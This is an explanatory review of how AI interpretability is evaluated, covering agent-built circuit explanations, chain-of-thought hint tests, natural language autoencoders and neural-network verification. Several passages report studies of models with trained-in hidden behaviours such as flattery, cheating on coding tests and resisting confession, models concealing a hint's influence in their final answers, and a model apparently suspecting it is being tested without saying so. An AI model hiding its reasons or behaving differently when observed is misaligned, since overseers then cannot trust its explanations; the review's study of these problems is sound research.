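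Agreement with a published account is also a poor standard if the account is wrong. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that takes information from the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still fit some of the prompts for which the researchers chose it, but an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

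An agent may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its investigations, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the paper. When asked about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude didn't claim to know the published findings, but it still guessed a similar algorithm.

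Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the GPT-2 circuit fell substantially once more than 70 per cent of the mixture was shuffled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. When less was shuffled, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

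### Swapping parts that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it takes information from and another that determines what it passes on. They exchange each set separately, measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, and average the two results to get a distance between the heads. They then score how well an agent has grouped the heads:

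score of a head = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the head is more similar to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
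|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automatic systems grouped the heads better than chance, and human researchers did better still on most circuits. Remembering a grouping can't raise an agent's score unless that grouping is good. But the test only evaluates groups, so an agent could put the right heads together and still describe their job wrongly. It is also unclear how far to trust the score. Haklay and colleagues support it partly by showing that groupings closer to the published ones tend to score higher, though they had just criticised the published groupings as a standard. The correlation was 0.74 for the GPT-2 indirect object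 circuit but only 0.03 for the Pythia one.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoid both problems by testing HyVE on 84 small models whose circuits implement known programs. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for "c, x, a" it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The researchers know what each of the 163 parts does, and the circuits are obscure enough that an agent is unlikely to have read about them. The table shows the results for four language models running HyVE.

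| Language model | Right type of part | Description quality (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Code ran without errors | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Ran on own hardware |

The 79 per cent for the type of part is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five types and 72 of the 163 parts are "mappers". An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44 per cent of the time. The description score is more relevant to anyone who wants an explanation. A correct description scores 1 and a partly correct one scores 0.5, and no model averaged above 0.59. In the program that counts "x", for example, the agent correctly wrote that one head calculates the running fraction,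 but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to the "x" letters. The head attends equally to all the letters so far and averages them.

On a sample of 17 parts, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but their experiments often failed to test those hypotheses properly. In a typical faulty plan, the agent would remove a part to see whether the answer got worse, which shows that the part matters but not that it does what the agent claims. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Better programming would fix those failures, but it would not fix experiments that test the wrong claim.

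Without tests, the share of tasks that HyVE identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude and 3 with GPT-5.4. Most of the correct answers, however, didn't depend on a test. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified 77 per cent of the tasks, the same share as HyVE with the same language model, but intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A score based on correct answers doesn't distinguish these guesses from explanations supported by experiments.

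The benchmark's circuits have fewer than two parts on average, so Khan and colleagues also tried the ten-part circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions as correct and two as partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it treated a part as causing the answer if the answer could be read from that part. This was only one circuit, but the result suggests that a high score on small, artificial models poorly predicts performance on ordinary language models.

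### Do interpretability tools help agents?

An agent can also investigate an answer without looking inside the model. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, agents edit a prompt, collect 30 new responses and count how often the behaviour still occurs. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error. Such an investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper models.

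This kind of explanation identifies what in the prompt led to the answer, but not how the model computed it. A user may need nothing more, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agents' explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes, and they trust only the measured effects of the edits.

The tools' output suggests why reading activations didn't help agents predict those effects. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour. But they said that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agents had to guess the connection, and the tools misled them about as often as they helped. The study didn't let agents patch or ablate activations, because they could then have nearly run the experiment whose result they were supposed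 to predict, so it doesn't show whether interventions would have helped.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools on 56 models they had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent could question each model and make ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to activations. It used another language model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue.

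Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the type that was easiest to investigate. On models with stronger training against confessing, agents did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Agents discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a tool that lists active features, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only generate varied prompts.

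Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons useful information often didn't help the agents. Agents underused or misused some tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or saw the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. For instance, features about the format of programming problems were evidence that the model cheats on coding tests, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so stronger models might use the same tools better.

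A tool can also seem useful because researchers compare it with an agent that asks the model too few questions. *Pando* (2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for this problem, in which the tool reveals something the agent could have learned by asking. Its benchmark uses models with known decision rules and limits the number of questions, so that researchers can measure what a tool adds.

### What is left for people to do

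None of these studies measured how many expert hours an agent saves. Automatic labelling and grouping clearly saves time on each graph, but the saving on a correct explanation depends on how many of the agent's explanations are wrong. If the agent needs no supervision,

expert hours per correct explanation = hours to check one ÷ share that are correct

Suppose an expert takes three hours to check an explanation and catches every error. If 80 per cent of an agent's explanations are correct, experts spend 3.75 hours for each correct one. If only 25 per cent are correct, they spend 12 hours, mostly on rejecting false explanations. At that rate, an agent would save little time over doing everything by hand. Automatic tests could filter out many bad explanations first, but researchers should probably write these tests themselves, since agents are worst at designing good ones.

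Barez and colleagues propose that programs find parts, rank them and draft explanations, while people set goals, investigate failures and draw conclusions. They worry that a language model with a systematic error will repeat it in every explanation it writes, and that people will trust the results because they look thorough. They therefore want experts to review a random sample of explanations, for example 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged. They also suggest testing whether the agent notices features built to fool it.

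Checking a 5 per cent sample of 10,000 explanations would take 1,500 hours, at three hours for each of the 500. If 50 of them were wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 13 per cent. Someone studying general patterns in a model's answers might accept that error rate. But the 9,500 unchecked explanations would include about 950 false ones, and no one could tell from the sample which ones they were. Anyone relying on a particular explanation would still need an expert to check it.

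## Can explanations in plain words replace expert analysis?

Some explanations need almost no expert time per answer. A model can explain its own answer, either in the reasoning it writes beforehand or in an account it gives afterwards. An activation verbaliser can describe the model's activations in a paragraph of ordinary language. Anyone can read these explanations in a minute, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

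### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't check a model's explanation directly, because they don't know what caused its answer. In a hint test, they create a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

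In 2025, Anthropic ran a study of this kind on models that reason in writing before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one of them, DeepSeek R1, acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 39 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

Some newer models acknowledge hints much more often in their reasoning, but rarely in their final answers. *Lie to Me* found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning texts, and that Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8 per cent. Their final answers mentioned the hint in 0.0, 3.0 and 5.3 per cent of cases.

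These rates also depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Across all the models in the study, a Claude Sonnet judge gave a rate of 69.7 per cent, while a program that combined text patterns with another language model gave 82.6 per cent. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the two methods' rates differed by 43 percentage points.

A hint test covers only one known cause, so an explanation can pass and still be wrong about everything else. Improvements on hint tests also may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. If stronger models stop following misleading hints, there will be fewer cases to test.

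### Predicting answers to altered questions

Counterfactual simulatability, a broader test, measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. It is similar to explanation utility, which researchers measure with human readers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, such as age. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

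normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, that is 9 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 30 per cent.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain information about how they decide. Reading a model's written reasoning instead of its explanation helped predictors by a similar amount. But explanations raised accuracy by only 4 to 11 percentage points, and even the best left nearly two-thirds of the prediction errors.

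Some explanations were misleading. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

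The models seemed to have most trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, and their misleading explanations didn't mainly hide social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the altered question changed the person's education, but no more common than usual if it changed their sex, race or age.

All of these tasks were choices between two options, and most presented each case as a short list of features, so the results may not hold for a long chatbot reply. An explanation can also help readers without being faithful, as the highlighted punctuation did.

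*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so a test based on one run can mislead. It also cites evidence that asking a model for explanations can make its answers less accurate.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider?

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. They conclude that models have some privileged access to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such access in a different way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

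Both results can be right. Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider the same training data about the target's behaviour. The outsiders in the other study didn't have that data. The same habits may produce both a model's answers and its explanations, so it could explain itself well without any access to the computation behind a particular answer. Larger models may also have abilities that these two lack.

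Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to make such predictions, and the models improved on behaviours they hadn't seen and on hint tests. They came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. A model with 397 billion parameters correctly attributed its answer to a hint 68 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers make predictions but misled strong readers, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong.

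Another approach is to compare the written reasoning with the model's activations. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They choose a few informative words in each sentence of the reasoning, build small attribution graphs for them, and measure how far the pattern of these graphs differs from the pattern of the written sentences. A large difference suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful. The method did better than earlier detectors on four datasets, but it doesn't identify the real reason for the answer, and attribution graphs are themselves incomplete.

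### How a verbaliser learns

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It receives only the activation and the question. Researchers train it on examples where they already know the answer, often because they put the information in the prompt. This works for facts they can plant, but they seldom know a model's reasons for an ordinary answer. The oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple changes in the wording of a question shifted the scores of oracles trained for the study by about 10 per cent.

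Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder or NLA, doesn't need known answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes it as a round trip from an activation to a text and back to an activation. Training works as follows:

1. A verbaliser and a reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study.
2. Claude reads many passages and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
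3. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for the descriptions that lead to the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

The reconstruction score is 1 minus the fraction of variance left unexplained, so a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

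### What the reconstruction score measures

A high score means that the text contains information about this particular activation, but the sentences may still be false, because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor. Training could even produce a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since the score fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French.

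*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well reconstruction scores separate true descriptions from false ones. For 40 conversations, it compared the true description of an activation with descriptions of eight other activations. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. But when compared with fluent descriptions of the same activation in which one, two or four claims had been made false, it scored higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The score is therefore very good at identifying which activation a text describes but poor at detecting a false claim in the text.

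*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found that false wording can help the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suggests how. A passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The three wrong names presumably still help the reconstructor recognise a passage about somebody's real name.

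The score can also rise while the descriptions become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for 500 steps. After the first 100, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how the model solved maths problems and when a text had been written.

### Invented and missing content

Lek and colleagues had a language model split NLA descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text that the model under study had read. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76 to 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. The descriptions are still informative as a whole. Another reader, which saw only the description, could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

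The share of false claims may be lower than these figures, because a correct claim about something the model inferred or planned would count as unsupported if it didn't appear in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls claims "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about a text's theme were more accurate than its claims about details. For example, an NLA correctly identified a passage as being about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

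It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase in all three models they repeated the training on.

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed Flow-NLA, which changes what training rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "it is horizontal" is useful but earns no reward, because the reconstructor's best single guess is the average of left and right, which is zero, the same as it would be without the explanation. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. The explanation now helps, because it rules out up and down. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

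| Model under study | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is a clear improvement, but most claims still lack support.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy in November. During the last 50 training steps, a language model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But when the researchers applied the reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague. The reward also can't directly improve claims about the model's reasoning, because the text doesn't show whether those claims are true.

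Verbalisers also leave things out. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could recover the gist and details of short texts from one activation in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, an activation oracle scored 0.38 for gist and 0.47 for details. Their own method, AVPO, reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer questions about it. It scored 0.63 and 0.62, though more than a third of its reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases.

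AVPO makes it easier to see where a wrong answer came from, because people can read the reconstructed text. But someone who wants to explain an answer normally already has the prompt, so they would learn nothing new from a perfect reconstruction of it.

### Is the verbaliser only restating the prompt?

The text-inversion objection is that a verbaliser may reconstruct the prompt from an activation and then add information that any reader could infer from the prompt. Given an activation from the Dallas prompt, it might recover the word "Dallas" and add "Texas" from its own training. The description would then mention Texas even if the model under study had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

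Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case that this objection can't explain. They used copies of the same model, each of which had learned to conceal a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Each copy received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The NLA named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

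Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can reveal more than the model reports when asked. For example, Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. Descriptions that only copied the text wouldn't produce this improvement. But the verbaliser is a language model with further training, so it may have made some of the inferences itself.

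Neither experiment shows that a verbaliser can explain an ordinary answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a secret planted by training stands out because it is absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary answer is usually in the prompt, and the verbaliser will probably mention what the prompt contains whether or not it affected the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing built a test for this problem. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps clearly helped the judge. They suggest that the model's activations may contain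 little information about what it would have done otherwise.

### What the text costs

A model can explain its own answer without any set-up, and the only expense is generating the text. A verbaliser must first be trained to read a particular model. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $1,700, not counting the warm-up or the engineers' time.

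Teams can share some of this work. NLAs often work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for, as they did in the secret-word experiment. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one verbaliser for several models and trains an adapter for each. One pass through the data in both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with a small verbaliser and 33.6 when a larger model read its own activations. The paper describes the output as a readout of what the activations contain, not a causal explanation.

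Reading the descriptions takes little time if someone knows where to look. The released NLAs produce about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 1,000-token conversation would take about 130,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues described only 5 per cent of positions, chosen mostly from the structure of the chat, and still kept nearly all of the success rate on three of four datasets. Success meant finding at least one description of a threat that the researchers had specified in advance. Someone who doesn't know what they are looking for may need to read much more.

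Checking claims is the larger part of the work. With Flow-NLA on Gemma-3-12B, a reader would check about 2.6 claims on average to find one that is supported (1 ÷ 0.392), compared with about 13.5 for the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing a claim with the prompt takes moments, but testing a claim about why the model answered as it did requires an experiment.

NLAs make it easy to test how changing a description affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. This is causal evidence for the plan, though the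 intervention worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect.

NLA descriptions may save less work if a capable model could guess the cause without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an NLA had suggested why Claude behaved oddly, including one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the accounts, which may have made guessing easier.

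### When the text is evidence

An acknowledgment in a model's reasoning that it used a hint is fairly good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the hint had no effect, as the results for DeepSeek R1 show. A general explanation, such as GPT-5.2's principle about active measures, is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on a case where competing explanations predict a different answer.

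A verbaliser's description is good evidence that the activations contain some information if that information isn't in the prompt or easily inferred from it, appears in descriptions at several positions, and doesn't appear in descriptions of a comparable model's activations. Whether the answer depends on that information is a separate question, as it was for "Texas" at the end of the Dallas prompt.

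Descriptions can also support comparisons between groups of conversations, even if many individual descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which Claude never voiced the suspicion. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards that suspicion and fell when they pushed the other way. A large difference in the rate between two evaluations is informative, but a rate of 20 per cent wouldn't mean that Claude was 20 per cent sure.

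Someone asking about a single answer can't rely on an average over many cases. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and its output gives the applicant's income as the reason. The bank can rerun the application with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If the decision reliably changes, the applicant has evidence that income mattered, whether or not the model's explanation was faithful.

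## What would a guaranteed explanation cost?

When a bank reruns a loan application with a higher income, it learns about two applications, the original and the altered one. A proof could cover every application that shares certain features with the original, including those nobody has tried. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the output, a verification program tries to prove that

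for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the claim. Passing a million tests proves the claim only if those tests cover every input in X.

### Features that force an answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason for a single answer as a set of input features whose current values guarantee the same output, whatever values the other features take.

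Suppose a bank's model gives 2 points for a low income, 1 for existing debts and 1 for a postcode on a certain list, and refuses the loan at 2 points or more. An applicant with all three scores 4 points and is refused. To test whether a set of features guarantees the refusal, we keep those features fixed and set the others to the values that help the applicant most.

| Held fixed | Lowest possible score | Always refused? |
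|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Debts | 1 | No |
| Postcode | 1 | No |
| Low income | 2 | Yes |
| Debts and postcode | 2 | Yes |

Low income is the smallest sufficient reason. Debts and postcode together are also sufficient, but neither is enough alone. An applicant given only the smallest reason would not learn that their postcode counted against them.

Sufficient reasons, like input attribution, relate only inputs to outputs, so they don't show whether a model memorised that Dallas goes with Austin or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

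The example was easy because the model just adds up points. For such models, Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Without a shortcut, we would have to check every combination of features, with each feature either fixed, free and set to yes, or free and set to no. Three features give 3³ = 27 combinations, and thirty give about 200 trillion.

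For neural networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues prove two discouraging results:

- Checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete. One counterexample refutes the claim, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms in all cases that there is none.
- Deciding whether some sufficient reason has at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe this would remain hard even for a machine that could do the check above instantly.

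*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the second problem is just as hard if we narrow the claim to let the free features move only a small distance from their present values. We could instead free one feature at a time until we reach a set from which nothing can be dropped, like debts and postcode, but every step requires the coNP check. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies the reverse question of which features would change the answer if they changed. When the alternative values come from a dataset, no polynomial-time method can find even a set from which nothing can be dropped, unless P = NP.

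These results describe the worst case. Many real networks are easier, or verification programs would be useless.

### What verification programs can handle

Most of these programs work out the range of values that each number in the network can take. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the following layer adds the two results, simple range arithmetic gives −4 to 4. But the sum is 2x₁, so the true range is −2 to 2. The wider range is correct but less useful. It comes from treating the two results as independent, when both depend on the same inputs. Better programs keep track of such dependencies. If the range is still too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases, whose number can grow exponentially.

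*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 comparison of 13 programs. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 Small has. But the number of parameters is evidently not the only limit, because the transformers for classifying images had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers. For these, the programs had to determine whether the network would give the same answer if every pixel changed by at most 1/255 of its range.

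None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves verifying a complete language model. One uses sentences, but the verified part is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives 30 numbers per sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

The programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The organisers want programs to eventually output proofs that others can check.

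Language models are harder partly because attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes it hard to keep the ranges narrow. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent on some wide networks by splitting the weights between two graphics processors, without loosening the bounds. That saving is still far from enough for a commercial chatbot.

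There are also limits that better hardware can't remove. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. The memory needed in the worst case therefore grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, whether or not P = NP. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by approximating a restricted kind of transformer with a simpler finite-state machine, then testing that machine. What this guarantees about the transformer depends on how good the approximation is.

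The most direct progress on a real language model comes from work on GPT-2 Small. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's predicted next token would stay the same under every small change to the numbers that represent the prompt. They certified this for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared the predicted token with the 19 next most likely tokens, but for only 20 of 50 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. Each prompt took about 18 seconds.

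These certificates aren't strict proofs, because they rely on an error estimate that was calculated from samples and then doubled for safety. The changes were also tiny, at most about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificates don't cover any rewording of the prompt.

### Proving how well a model does a task

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation to shorten a proof about a whole behaviour. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

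The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy. The table shows averages for four of them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
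|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths and ignore order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding ranges | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes much less work because it only has to examine sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on all the simple sequences related to a sequence with more different numbers, it must be right on that sequence too. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points.

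The bounds loosen because a proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume the unexplained parts take the values that would do the most damage, which they call pessimal ablation, whereas causal scrubbing fills those parts in at random.

This makes a large difference when there are many small errors. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each add an unpredictable amount between −1 and 1 to a score, and the right answer leads by 30 points. If the errors are independent, their total is usually within about 6 points of zero, so an experimenter would practically never see a wrong answer. But the total could be −100, and a proof has to allow for that unless someone can show why the errors don't all push the score in the same direction.

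Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny models. One pattern in the table of attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern was a good approximation. But the table is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

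### Measuring an explanation in computation

This approach measures an explanation by the number of operations needed to check the proof and the performance the proof guarantees. An explanation is better on both measures if it leads to a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. A vague explanation can't do well, since the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation doesn't specify.

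Gross and colleagues' results partly support using proofs this way. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. But even in the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

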